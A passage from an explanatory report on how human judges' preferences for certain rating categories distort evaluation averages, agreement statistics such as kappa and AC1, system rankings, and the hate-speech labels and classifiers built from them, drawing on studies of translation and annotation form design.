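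The genocide question shows how this could happen. A comment either calls for killing a group of people or it does not, so whether a judge chooses "agree" or "strongly agree" may depend mostly on the judge's preference for strong answers. Kennedy and colleagues call the options subjective and ambiguous, and suggest clearer ones for future work.

Thresholds can be in the wrong order even when workers understand the order of the answers, if they rarely want the middle categories. This can also happen if some judges use the whole scale while others use only its ends. Response style would then cause the disorder, and merging categories would discard real distinctions made by the judges who use the whole scale. One set of thresholds for everybody cannot show which explanation is right, but separate thresholds for each judge could, if each judge had rated enough comments.

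Severity was easier to estimate. Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 0.94 for their estimates of workers' severity, so most of the variation in those estimates reflected real differences between workers. Each worker completed a single batch of 26 comments, in a median time of 49 minutes, so the figure applies only to one sitting.

To find unsuitable judges, the researchers used infit, a statistic that compares how far a judge's ratings stray from the model's predictions with how far they should stray by chance:

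infit = sum of squared prediction errors / sum of the variances that the model expects

The expected value of infit is 1. Higher values mean that a judge's ratings are noisier than the model predicts. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that judges with lower values may have favoured certain answers. They excluded judges whose infit was below 0.37 or above 1.9, as well as those who rarely noticed that a comment was about an identity group. This removed 24% of the judges.

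Low infit is an unreliable sign of a favourite category, though. The central judge in the earlier table would have an infit of about 0.43 on middling answers alone, because the ratings vary less than the model predicts. On an equal mixture of poor, middling and good answers, the same judge would have an infit of about 1.13. A 3 or a 4 for a good answer is unlikely under the model, and such ratings raise infit by more than the steady ratings of middling answers lower it. Kennedy and colleagues gave every worker comments from across the whole range, so some workers with a strong preference for the middle could have passed this check.

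### What the data must contain

No model can separate judges from items unless the ratings contain information that distinguishes them. Researchers call this the problem of identification. In the Rasch formula, for example, an answer of quality 2 and a judge of severity 0 give the same probabilities as an answer of quality 3 and a judge of severity 1. Software therefore fixes a reference point, usually by setting the average severity to 0. The estimates are then relative, so a judge is severe or lenient only compared with the other judges.

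Even that comparison requires shared items. If one panel gives 100 essays an average of 3.5 and another gives 100 different essays an average of 3.0, the difference could come from the essays or the panels. Random assignment helps, because large random sets of essays should be about equally good. A more direct solution is a crossed design, in which judges rate some of the same items. Kennedy and colleagues gave every worker six comments from a small reference set and 20 from a larger pool, in which each comment was meant to receive four ratings. They checked that all the workers and comments formed a single connected network. Some of the reference comments received more than 1,000 ratings. As with recordings shared between listening tests, overlap at only one end of the scale could have missed differences elsewhere.

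When the correct labels are unknown, a researcher needs at least three judges to estimate each judge's error rates. Two judges who label the same comments harmful or harmless can produce four combinations of labels, whose frequencies give three independent figures. But two error rates for each judge and the share of harmful comments make five unknowns. Three judges produce eight combinations and seven independent figures, which is just enough to estimate the seven unknowns. In practice researchers want more than three judges, because three leave no spare information for checking whether the judges made their errors independently.

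Reversing the question can show how strong a judge's acquiescence is, without known answers or other judges. Suppose a judge says "yes" to "Is this answer helpful?" for 70% of a set of answers, and "yes" to "Is this answer unhelpful?" for 50% of the same answers. The two figures should add up to 100%, but they add up to 120%. If the judge leans towards "yes" equally in both cases, each figure is 10 points too high and the judge really finds 60% of the answers helpful. This works only if the two questions are true opposites. A judge who thinks some answers are neither helpful nor unhelpful would say "no" to both questions about those answers, which would hide some of the acquiescence.

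Swapping the order does the same for position preference. Suppose judges compare answers X and Y many times. They choose the answer shown first 84% of the time when it is X, and 31% of the time when it is Y. The z values are 1 and −0.5:

lean towards the first position = ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25

preference for X = ½ × (1 + 0.5) = 0.75

Without the position preference, X would win about 77% of the time in either order. A single comparison in each order is not enough to estimate this, because a judge who picked the first answer both times might prefer the first position or might have found the answers equal and chosen at random.

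A method can also avoid these requirements by assuming something about opinions. *Constrained Dual Scaling for Detecting Response Styles in Categorical Data* adds the boundaries between categories to each person's ranking of the objects. If someone rates three objects 3, 3 and 4, both 3s lie between the boundaries at 2.5 and 3.5, and the 4 lies above 3.5. The method then searches for groups of people whose boundaries are unevenly spaced, but it assumes that the objects have one underlying order of preference, such as that of the average person. If a group of people really does like everything in the study, the method could wrongly classify them as acquiescent.

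A bias that all the judges share is the hardest to detect, and more judges may not help. Kennedy and colleagues warn that judges can agree reliably on a biased answer. Suppose 300 of 1,000 comments are harmful according to the task's definition, another 200 are rude but harmless, and every judge labels all 500 harmful. The Dawid–Skene method would estimate that half the comments are harmful and that every judge is perfect. Each judge's actual false-alarm rate is 200/700, or 29%. Similarly, a many-facet model with average severity fixed at 0 would attribute a whole panel's leniency to better answers.

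The Dawid–Skene method fails when judges make the same mistakes on the same comments, as people who share a threshold tend to do with borderline cases. Even if three judges all had judge B's false-alarm rate of 30.9%, the method could still recover that rate if they made their mistakes on different comments, because their disagreements would expose the mistakes.

Finding a bias that the whole panel shares requires information from outside the panel. Reversed questions can reveal acquiescence, and swapped orders can reveal position preference, because the researcher knows how an unbiased judge's answers should change. To check a shared threshold, the researcher needs items with known answers. These are easy to get for maths problems, but for hate speech they have to come from other people, such as experts. Comparing the panel with the experts would show where their thresholds differ, but without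 an agreed definition of hate speech it would not show whose threshold was right.

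## What does the bias do to averages, agreement and rankings?

Many evaluations report an average rating for each system, a measure of agreement between judges, and a ranking, without fitting a model of the judges. Judges' preference for certain categories can distort all three, and sometimes the distortion looks like an interesting result.

### Averages depend on who rated what

Suppose two chatbots are equally good, and unbiased judges would give each an average of 3.5. Lenient judges add 0.25 to every rating and severe ones subtract 0.25. If lenient judges supply 70% of the first chatbot's ratings and 30% of the second's, the averages are:

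first chatbot: 3.5 + 0.70 × 0.25 − 0.30 × 0.25 = 3.6

second chatbot: 3.5 + 0.30 × 0.25 − 0.70 × 0.25 = 3.4

The first chatbot seems better by 0.2 points. More ratings from the same mix of judges would only make this false gap look more certain. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the gap has a standard error of 0.14 with 100 ratings per chatbot, so it could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 ratings per chatbot, the standard error is 0.014, and the same gap looks very unlikely to be chance. Recruiting more judges can help, but only if the researcher assigns them to chatbots at random, so that each chatbot tends to get a similar share of lenient judges.

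In a crossed design, every judge rates both chatbots, which removes the gap. A lenient judge adds 0.25 to both averages, so the difference between them stays at zero. The averages still depend on the panel. If 70% of the judges are lenient, both chatbots average 3.6.

A cheaper plan also works for comparing systems. Judges can rate different inputs, as long as each judge rates every system's output for the inputs they receive. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested this plan on machine translation in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. For each of 181 documents, three professional translators had rated every system's version. Riley and colleagues drew subsets of these ratings to simulate many smaller evaluations, then counted how often a second evaluation kept the order of every pair of systems that had differed significantly in the first.

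For English to German, this happened about twice as often when one translator rated all the versions of a document as when the simulation assigned versions without restriction. Giving each translator equal numbers of outputs from every system, but from different documents, generally helped less. That plan balances a translator's overall severity across systems but not, say, strictness about style in one kind of text.

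For a fixed number of ratings, rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. The judges were all professionals who knew the task well, so the result could differ for untrained workers.

### How far apart are professional judges?

The shift of 0.25 in the chatbot example was arbitrary, and real shifts can be much larger. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark the errors in translations of news. Most major errors added 5 points to the score and most minor ones added 1, so lower scores are better. Six translators worked on each language pair. Each rated about half the documents, and rated all ten translations of each one, including those by humans.

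| Average error points | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Most lenient judge | 1.69 | 3.50 |
| Most severe judge | 2.45 | 6.27 |
| Gap between these judges | 0.76 | 2.77 |
| Best machine system | 2.02 | 5.03 |
| Worst machine system | 2.99 | 5.85 |
| Gap between these systems | 0.97 | 0.82 |

For Chinese to English, the gap between judges was more than three times the gap between the best and worst machine systems. Some of the gap between judges may come from the documents, since no two judges had exactly the same set, but each judge rated dozens of them, which should reduce this effect.

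With judges this far apart, a moderately uneven allocation of outputs to judges could reverse the order of the best and worst systems. Suppose the most severe judge had rated 65% of the best system's output and 35% of the worst system's, and the most lenient judge had rated the rest. The difference in severity would have favoured the worst system by 0.30 × 2.77 = 0.83 points, slightly more than the real difference between the systems. This could not happen in the study because every judge rated every system.

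Riley and colleagues looked through their own data and suspected that such gaps come mostly from differences in harshness, where one judge has a lower threshold than another for calling an error "major" rather than "minor". Under the scoring scheme that Freitag and colleagues used, each such disagreement usually makes a difference of 4 points.

Judges with similar totals can also favour different error categories. Two of the German judges averaged 1.79 and 1.76 points, but the first gave 0.82 points for accuracy errors and the second gave 1.21. The first gave more points in other categories, partly by marking more phrases as awkward in style. A score for accuracy alone would therefore make the second judge seem almost 50% more severe.

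### Spread and correlation

Central tendency shrinks the differences between items, even when it leaves the overall average unchanged. In the earlier example with the many-facet model, a typical judge's average ratings for a poor and a good answer were 3 points apart, while the central judge's were only 2 points apart. Random variation shrinks too, so the smaller difference is not necessarily harder to detect. But the shrinkage does cause trouble when there is a fixed target. If a company releases a new version only when it beats the old one by 0.3 points, a real improvement of 0.36 would shrink to 0.24 and miss the target.

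Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and professional translators rate the English-to-German translations on a scale from 0 to 6. The crowd's averages ran from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ran from 3.32 to 5.16, a range four times as wide. The crowd's range may be narrow because the workers preferred the upper categories or because they missed errors. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) favours the second explanation for a similar result. Non-experts in that study saw a smaller gap between a machine system and a human translation than experts did, and agreed less with one another.

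The order of the systems supports this too. The professionals ranked a heavily paraphrased human translation third, ahead of every machine, while the crowd ranked it fifth. Shrinking all the differences evenly would not have changed its rank. Freitag and colleagues think that crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to rate, which would be a content bias.

Severity can also make unrelated qualities seem related. Suppose judges rate answers for friendliness and accuracy, and neither quality goes with the other. In each set of ratings, differences between the answers contribute a variance of 0.75 and differences in the judges' severity contribute 0.25. If each judge is equally severe about both qualities, the correlation in the pooled ratings is:

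0.25 / (0.75 + 0.25) = 0.25

If friendlier answers were somewhat less accurate, with a true correlation of −0.33, the pooled correlation would be zero and would hide the trade-off. Extreme responding can have a similar effect when most answers are good, because some judges give 5s for both qualities where others give 4s.

Calculating the correlation separately for each judge removes the part due to severity, because severity is constant within one judge's ratings. It would not remove a halo effect, which varies from answer to answer.

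### Agreement from a favourite category

High agreement between judges seems to show that they can all recognise the same quality. But two judges with the same favourite category will often agree whatever they are rating. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a coefficient, kappa, that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two judges would agree if each used every category as often as they actually did but chose independently of the other. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it equals chance agreement, and negative when it is lower than chance.

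Two pairs of judges might each label 100 answers as helpful or not and agree on 90 of them:

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "yes" | 45 | 85 |
| Only one judge says "yes" | 5 + 5 | 5 + 5 |
| Both say "no" | 45 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

Both judges in the second pair say "yes" 90% of the time, so their chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Their agreement could exceed chance by at most 18 percentage points, and it did so by 8.

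Correcting for chance agreement matters most when judges pay little attention to the answers. Suppose two judges rate answers from 1 to 5 without reading them. Both choose scores at random, giving a 4 to 80% of the answers and each of the other four scores to 5%. They agree on 0.8² + 4 × 0.05² = 65% of the answers, which might look respectable in a published table. Their chance agreement is also 65%, so kappa is zero.

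### Kappa's paradoxes and its rivals

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa in 1990. The first is that kappa can be low when agreement is high, as with the second pair of judges above. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives a more extreme case. Two judges both call 118 of 125 people positive and disagree about the other seven. They agree 94% of the time, but kappa is about −0.02.

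The second paradox is that kappa can be higher when judges use the categories differently. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compare pairs of judges, each pair agreeing on 60% of items. In one pair, the judges say "yes" to 60% and 70% of the items, and kappa is 0.13. In another, they say "yes" to 60% and 30%, and kappa is 0.26. The second pair differ far more in severity, so the agreement expected by chance is lower (46% rather than 54%) and kappa is higher. Scott's pi, an older coefficient, averages the two judges' shares before calculating chance agreement. It gives 0.12 and 0.19, which narrows the gap but still puts the second pair ahead.

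Several coefficients have the same form as kappa but estimate chance agreement differently. The Brennan–Prediger coefficient, one of those in AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, sets chance agreement to one divided by the number of categories, which assumes that people who guess are equally likely to choose any category.

Gwet's coefficient, AC1, starts from the idea that agreement by chance can happen only when at least one judge is guessing. Cohen's formula treats every rating as a possible guess, even on items that both judges plainly understand. With two categories, Gwet assumes that a judge who guesses tosses a fair coin, which produces agreement half the time. He cannot observe how often judges guess, so he estimates it from p, the average share of "yes" answers:

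chance agreement = ½ × 4p(1 − p) = 2p(1 − p)

The estimated share of guesses, 4p(1 − p), is 1 when the answers split evenly and close to 0 when nearly all are the same. For the second pair of judges, p is 0.9, chance agreement is 0.18 and AC1 is 0.88. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives a version of AC1 for more than two categories, which can be tried on the judges who favour "4".

Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer B, a coefficient that Bangdiwala devised. Its numerator is the sum, across categories, of the squared number of items that both judges put in that category. Its denominator is the sum, across categories, of one judge's total for the category multiplied by the other's.

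| Coefficient | 45 "yes", 45 "no", 10 disagreements | 85 "yes", 5 "no", 10 disagreements | Both say "yes" to 90% at random | Both pick "4" for 80% at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| Brennan–Prediger | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

The alternatives to kappa avoid the first paradox but give high scores to judges who choose at random. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, trace this to the formula for chance agreement. AC1 uses 2p(1 − p), but if two independent judges each say "yes" with probability p, that is the chance that they *disagree*. It falls as answers become more lopsided, while agreement by chance becomes more likely. Two judges who each say "yes" to 90% of items can disagree on at most 20%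 of them. Even at that maximum, AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

Gwet argues that AC1 is closer than kappa to the true level of agreement. But Vach and Gerke point out that he defines the true level using the same model of guessing that led him to AC1, which biases the comparison in its favour. They also defend kappa's sensitivity to lopsided answers, because 80% agreement is much less impressive when both judges say "yes" 90% of the time than when they say it half the time.

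Gwet's AC1 assumes that judges guess less when their ratings are lopsided. Response category bias violates this assumption, because judges who pick "4" whenever they are unsure produce lopsided ratings by guessing. AC1 makes more sense when other evidence shows that the items really are unevenly spread across categories and that the judges rarely guess. Kappa is safer when the concern is that judges favour one category.

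Verbal labels add to the confusion. A common scale from Landis and Koch calls a kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", although *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that they acknowledged the boundaries were arbitrary. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) applied these labels to AC1 as well, and many others followed, according to Vach and Gerke. If AC1 is labelled this way, the two judges who rated answers without reading them would show "substantial" agreement.

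Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested reporting agreement separately for each category. In the example with 85 joint "yes" answers, when one judge says "yes" the other agrees 94% of the time, but when one says "no" the other agrees only 50% of the time. These two figures are more useful than any single coefficient because they show where the judges disagree. For larger panels and more categories, *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* similarly advises checking the kappa of each category.

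### A shared default on hard items

Kappa removes the agreement that comes from a preference affecting all items alike, but not the agreement that comes from a habit judges share only when they are unsure. *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement* (Uebersax, 1987) shows why the difficulty of the items matters. If two doctors each recognise any case of a disorder with a probability of 0.7, both will recognise 49% of cases. If half the cases are easy (0.9) and half are hard (0.5), each doctor still recognises 70%, but they agree more often because they find the same cases hard, and both now recognise 53%.

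A shared default strengthens this effect. Suppose two judges label 100 comments, 50 of which are harmful. Both label the same 80 correctly, but the other 20, of which 10 are harmful, are too ambiguous for either judge to tell.

| What the judges do with the 20 hard comments | Agreement | Kappa | Each judge's expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each guesses with a fair coin | 90% | 0.80 | 90% |
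| Each says "harmful" 90% of the time | 96% | 0.93 | 90% |
| Both always say "harmful" | 100% | 1.00 | 90% |
| One always says "harmful", the other always "harmless" | 80% | 0.62 | 90% |

The judges are equally good at recognising harmful comments in all of these rows, but kappa ranges from 0.62 to 1. An instruction such as "when in doubt, choose harmful" could therefore produce excellent agreement without making the labels more accurate. The instruction might still be sensible if missing a harmful comment has serious consequences, but the rise in kappa would not be evidence that it worked.

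If judges had the same accuracy but their errors fell independently on any of the 100 comments, their kappa would be only 0.64. Uebersax concludes that researchers can't infer the quality of a procedure from kappa unless they know how judges make their decisions, which they usually don't. He accepts that kappa can show whether judges agree more often than they would by chance, but considers this a minor concern in practice.

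### When does the ranking survive?

If every judge rates every system and each judge's bias shifts all their ratings by the same amount, the bias doesn't change the ranking of the systems. Real judges come fairly close to this when they rate many documents. Riley and colleagues compared the system rankings produced by pairs of translators, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Across all the documents that both translators rated, tau averaged 0.69 for German and 0.85 for Chinese, which means they put roughly 85% and 92% of pairs of systems in the same order. On single documents, tau averaged only 0.40 and 0.29.

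Riley and colleagues measured only how stable the rankings were, and they acknowledge that making a ranking more stable could make it less accurate. For Chinese, the simulated evaluations gave more stable rankings when the workload was very uneven, with nearly all of a batch going to one translator. This was probably because different translators reached similar overall rankings but varied a lot from document to document. For German, sharing the work equally gave more stable rankings. Riley and colleagues recommend equal shares.

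The ranking is less reliable when systems score close together and judges see different parts of their output. In the 2020 evaluation at WMT, an annual machine translation competition, crowd workers rated Chinese-to-English translations from 0 to 100. DeepMind's system came first on the raw averages with 77.96, and VolcTrans came fifth with 77.47. When the organisers rescaled the scores to correct for how severe each judge was, VolcTrans came first and DeepMind sixth. Professionals who later marked errors for Freitag and colleagues gave these two systems the same places among the machines. But rescaling could not correct for errors that the crowd had missed, and it still left a human translation in last place, while the professionals ranked both human translations above every machine.

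Unevenly spaced thresholds can reverse a ranking even when the same judge rates everything. Judges A and B from the start of the report rated answers of quality 1, 2, 3 and 4. A, whose thresholds are evenly spaced, gave them 2, 3, 4 and 5, while B, who favours the middle category, gave them 3, 3, 3 and 4. Suppose one chatbot gives two answers of quality 3, and another gives one of quality 1 and one of quality 4. A's ratings average 4 for the first chatbot and 3.5 for the second, but B's average 3 for the first and 3.5 for the second, so B ranks them in the opposite order.

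| | Steady chatbot (3 and 3) | Uneven chatbot (1 and 4) | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 3.0 | 2.5 | steady |
| Judge A | 4.0 | 3.5 | steady |
| Judge B | 3.0 | 3.5 | uneven |

B rates the best answer above the rest but gives the worst one the same rating as the steady chatbot's answers, so the bad answer does not count against the uneven chatbot. A panel of judges like B would reach the same wrong result in a crossed design. Comparing A's and B's ratings answer by answer would not reveal a contradiction either, because they never put two answers in opposite orders.

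## How does it change labelled datasets and the classifiers trained on them?

Many projects collect human judgements to produce a labelled dataset. Researchers count the labels to estimate how common something is, such as hate speech on a website. Developers use them to train a classifier, a program that assigns labels to new items. A judge's preference for one category affects both the estimates and the classifier.

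### Correcting the count

Consider again the two moderators from the signal detection example. Judge A labels 84% of harmful comments and 16% of harmless ones "harmful". Judge B draws the line lower, so the figures are 93.3% and 30.9%. If 20% of all comments are truly harmful, the two judges will label these shares "harmful":

judge A: 0.20 × 0.84 + 0.80 × 0.16 = 29.6%

judge B: 0.20 × 0.933 + 0.80 × 0.309 = 43.4%

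Both judges label too many comments as harmful, even though A favours neither category. Harmless comments are four times as common as harmful ones, so false alarms far outnumber misses. Of B's "harmful" labels, 57% are wrong.

Anyone who knows a judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate can work backwards to the true share by rearranging the earlier formula for the labelled share:

labelled share = false-alarm rate + true share × (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

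true share = (labelled share − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

The last line is the Rogan–Gladen correction, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who described it in 1978 for medical screening tests. It gives the right answer for both judges:

judge A: (0.296 − 0.16) / (0.84 − 0.16) = 0.20

judge B: (0.434 − 0.309) / (0.933 − 0.309) = 0.20

In practice the two rates are estimates, and the correction magnifies their errors. If a researcher measured B's false-alarm rate on 100 comments known to be harmless, the estimate would have a margin of error of about ±9 percentage points. That alone would give the corrected share a margin of about ±12 points, so the researcher could say only that between 8% and 32% of comments were harmful. The rates also have to hold for the new comments. A batch with more rude but harmless comments would raise B's false-alarm rate, and a correction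 based on the old rate would be too small.

The correction also can't show which labels are wrong, so it repairs a count but not a training set.

### What a classifier learns from a judge

A classifier learns how often judges gave each label to each kind of item, and it usually assigns the most common label for that kind. Whether it reproduces a judge's bias depends on which items the judge mislabels.

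If B's false alarms were spread at random over the harmless comments, B would label about 31% of each kind of harmless comment "harmful". That is less than half, so a good classifier trained on enough of B's labels would call them all harmless and make fewer mistakes than B.

A judge with a low threshold doesn't err at random, though. The false alarms cluster on borderline comments. Suppose 1,000 comments include 200 harmful ones, 240 that are rude but harmless and 560 that are polite:

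| Kind of comment | A labels "harmful" | B labels "harmful" | Classifier trained on A's labels | Classifier trained on B's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (200) | 84% | 93.3% | harmful | harmful |
| Rude but harmless (240) | 40% | 64% | harmless | harmful |
| Polite (560) | 6% | 17% | harmless | harmless |

These percentages give the same overall rates for A and B as before, apart from rounding. But the classifier trained on A's labels flags 20% of comments, which is correct, while the one trained on B's labels flags 44%. Each classifier reproduces its judge's cut-off but not the judge's random errors. The classifiers differ by 24 percentage points, compared with 14 for the judges, because B's classifier always flags a rude comment that B flags 64% of the time.

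Developers would normally look for such a problem by testing the classifier on items it has not seen. This doesn't help if the test labels come from the same judge:

| Classifier | Accuracy against B's labels | Accuracy against A's labels | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on A's labels | 73.8% | 83.8% | 100% |
| Trained on B's labels | 80.5% | 79.0% | 76% |

A developer who had only B's labels would choose the worse classifier. In the dissertation *Improving Annotation Quality*, Beck (2025) advises having different people label the training data and the test data, so that a model does not score higher for learning one person's quirks. This is sensible, but it would not reveal a cut-off that both groups share, perhaps because they used the same form.

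The cut-off also depends on who the judges are. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), a study of misogynistic tweets, women labelled an average of 42.4% of tweets as hate speech and men 31.4%. At those rates, a panel that was 70% women would label about 39% and a panel that was 70% men about 35%. Neither figure is plainly the biased one, but a classifier trained on either panel's labels would still output that panel's view as if it were the correct answer.

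### One question or two

The labelling form can move the cut-off even when the judges and the items stay the same. *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which people labelled tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. An early presentation of the experiment, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022), describes the design. The researchers had 1,007 people label 20 tweets using one of three forms, each with or without a "don't know" option.

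One form had a single question with three options. On the second, annotators first judged whether the tweet was hate speech, and judged whether it contained offensive language only if they had answered "no". On the third, they judged offensive language first, and hate speech only if they had answered "yes".

| Form | Hate speech | Offensive language | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
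| Hate speech first | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| Offensive language first | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

The remainder is the "neither" answers plus any "don't knows". If judges avoid work, they should choose labels that require only one answer more often, and they did in the two forms with a second question. "Hate speech" required one answer when it came first and two when it came second, and its share was 7 points higher when it came first. "Neither" required one answer when offensive language came first and two when hate speech came first, and the remainder was 9 points larger when offensive language came first.

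Besides effort, the way annotators define the terms could explain the difference. Someone who regards hate speech and offensive language as separate categories might answer "no" to the question about offensive language because the tweet is hateful, and would then never see the question about hate speech. There were only 20 tweets, so a few answered this way could account for much of the difference.

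The preceding tweets had an even larger effect. Judges labelled moderately hateful tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after less hateful ones and 33% of the time after more hateful ones. This matches the contrast effects found in listening tests.

### Five layouts and five sets of classifiers

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, also trained classifiers on the labels from each form. They chose 3,000 tweets from an existing collection of 25,000, including some on which earlier judges had agreed and some on which they had disagreed. They recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and randomly assigned each to one of five form layouts. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets. Every tweet received three labels per layout, for a total of 44,900 after two people's data were lost.

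This time judges could say that a tweet was both hateful and offensive, and no answer led to an extra question. The layouts differed only in how they divided up the work:

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Classifier's balanced accuracy, offensive | Classifier's balanced accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 0.772 | 0.690 |
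| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 0.792 | 0.704 |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 0.802 | 0.681 |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 0.797 | 0.701 |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 0.794 | 0.696 |

The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 26.8% to 33.5%, and the share labelled as offensive language ranged from 51.6% to 59.0%. If the judges' impressions of the tweets followed a bell curve, each gap would correspond to moving the threshold by about a fifth of a standard deviation. For hate speech, the highest share is a quarter larger than the lowest, which would matter to anyone reporting how much hate speech a website contains.

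The one-screen layout produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is the most common layout in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks. Some judges may have ticked only one box when both applied, to save effort. Seeing the two options together may also have made judges think harder about the difference between them. The hate-speech button always came first, so the experiment can't show whether button order mattered, and Kern and colleagues regret not including a version with the buttons reversed.

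Fatigue may explain some of the other differences. When judges went through all the tweets twice, their use of the offensive language label fell by 4.6 points on the second pass, and their use of the hate speech label fell by 1.7. Beck's dissertation reports a similar but small decline over the course of a labelling task.

### Did the classifiers inherit the difference?

Kern and colleagues trained their classifiers on 2,250 of the tweets and tested them on the other 750. They used BERT, a language model from 2018 that is very small by current standards, with about 110 million parameters. They repeated the training ten times for each layout and averaged the results.

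Balanced accuracy, in the table above, is the average of a classifier's accuracy on positive tweets and on negative ones. The figures come from a test set that combined the labels from all five layouts. The best and worst layouts differed by only 0.030 for offensive language and 0.023 for hate speech, and no layout was best for both labels.

The levels of agreement between the classifiers are better evidence of inheritance. Kern and colleagues measured them with Krippendorff's alpha, a coefficient on the same scale as kappa. On offensive language, the classifiers trained on labels from the four layouts with separate screens agreed with each other at 0.86 to 0.90, but the classifier trained on labels from the one-screen layout agreed with them at only 0.68 to 0.75.

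The judges' own majority labels showed a similar but smaller split. Labels from the four layouts with separate screens agreed with one another at 0.70 to 0.74, and labels from the one-screen layout agreed with them at 0.63 to 0.66. The gap may be wider between the classifiers because training removes the judges' random errors and keeps their cut-off. But hate speech showed no such pattern, and Kern and colleagues don't report how many tweets each classifier flagged, which would be the most direct check.

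Kern and colleagues' classifiers did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from the others, contrary to the prediction from the example with judges A and B, where each classifier scored best on test labels from its own judge. This is probably because the thresholds moved so little. The tweets whose majority label changed were ones on which judges were almost evenly split. If 48% of judges call a tweet offensive in one layout and 53% do in another, a classifier that predicts the minority label loses only about 5 points of accuracy on that tweet.

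Scores also depended on which layout was used to collect the test labels. Classifiers for offensive language scored below average on test labels from the one-screen layout, whichever layout had supplied their training data, while classifiers for hate speech scored highest on those test labels. The tweets were the same each time, so a developer could make a classifier look better or worse by changing only the form that the test judges filled in.

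It is uncertain how far these results apply to newer classifiers. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 4, label the same 3,000 tweets. The share labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the form of the task. For a given model, changing the task moved the shares more than it had for people. The standard deviation across versions of the task was 5.1 percentage points for hate speech, compared with 2.7 for the human judges, although the models and the humans were not given the same versions.

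The models also responded to the layout differently from people. Asking for both labels together lowered the share that people called offensive by 6.0 points and raised the models' share by 2.7 points. A developer therefore can't use tests on people to predict how a form will affect automated labels. Reiter and colleagues did not train classifiers on these labels, which they name as future work, so the BERT experiment remains the more direct evidence on what happens after training.

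### When one answer costs more work

Some labelling tasks require more work for one answer than for another. In *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2022), judges had to supply two more labels only if they marked a comment as hateful. For *SOLD* (2022), a collection of Sinhala tweets, judges who called a tweet offensive also had to mark the words that made it so. The extra detail is useful, but the work of providing it gives judges a reason to choose "not hateful" or "not offensive", just as follow-up questions give survey respondents a reason to say "no".

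The same problem can arise when people check computer-suggested labels. Accepting a suggestion takes one click, while rejecting it may mean finding the right answer. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,784 people in *Bias in the Loop*. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a suggested value for a certain year and type of emission. The researchers presented the suggestions as an AI's but had written them themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

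The experiment varied three things independently. Half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, and the others only had to mark it as incorrect. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all incorrect. Half the participants could win a £0.75 bonus, on top of the basic pay of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The researchers scored everyone on the last seven tables, where four suggestions were incorrect and three were correct.

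People who had to supply a value rejected significantly fewer suggestions. They accepted more of the wrong ones but also rejected fewer of the right ones. In signal detection terms, they had a higher threshold for saying "incorrect". Beck and colleagues call this tendency weak.

Requiring people to supply a value did not make the data worse overall. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it (p = 0.028), and there was no difference in a regression that controlled for age, sex, attitudes and other factors. With four wrong suggestions and three right ones, a 2-point gain requires a considerable drop in false alarms. For example, if the share of wrong suggestions that people missed rose by 3 percentage points, the share of right ones they rejected must have fallen by about 9 points.

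Laziness alone would not easily produce that gain. Someone who has to type in the right value must first find it in the table, and may discover that it matches the suggestion. The requirement could therefore have discouraged some people from reporting errors and made others check more carefully. In either case, a company that measured its system's error rate by counting corrections would mistake the effect of changing the form for an improvement in the system.

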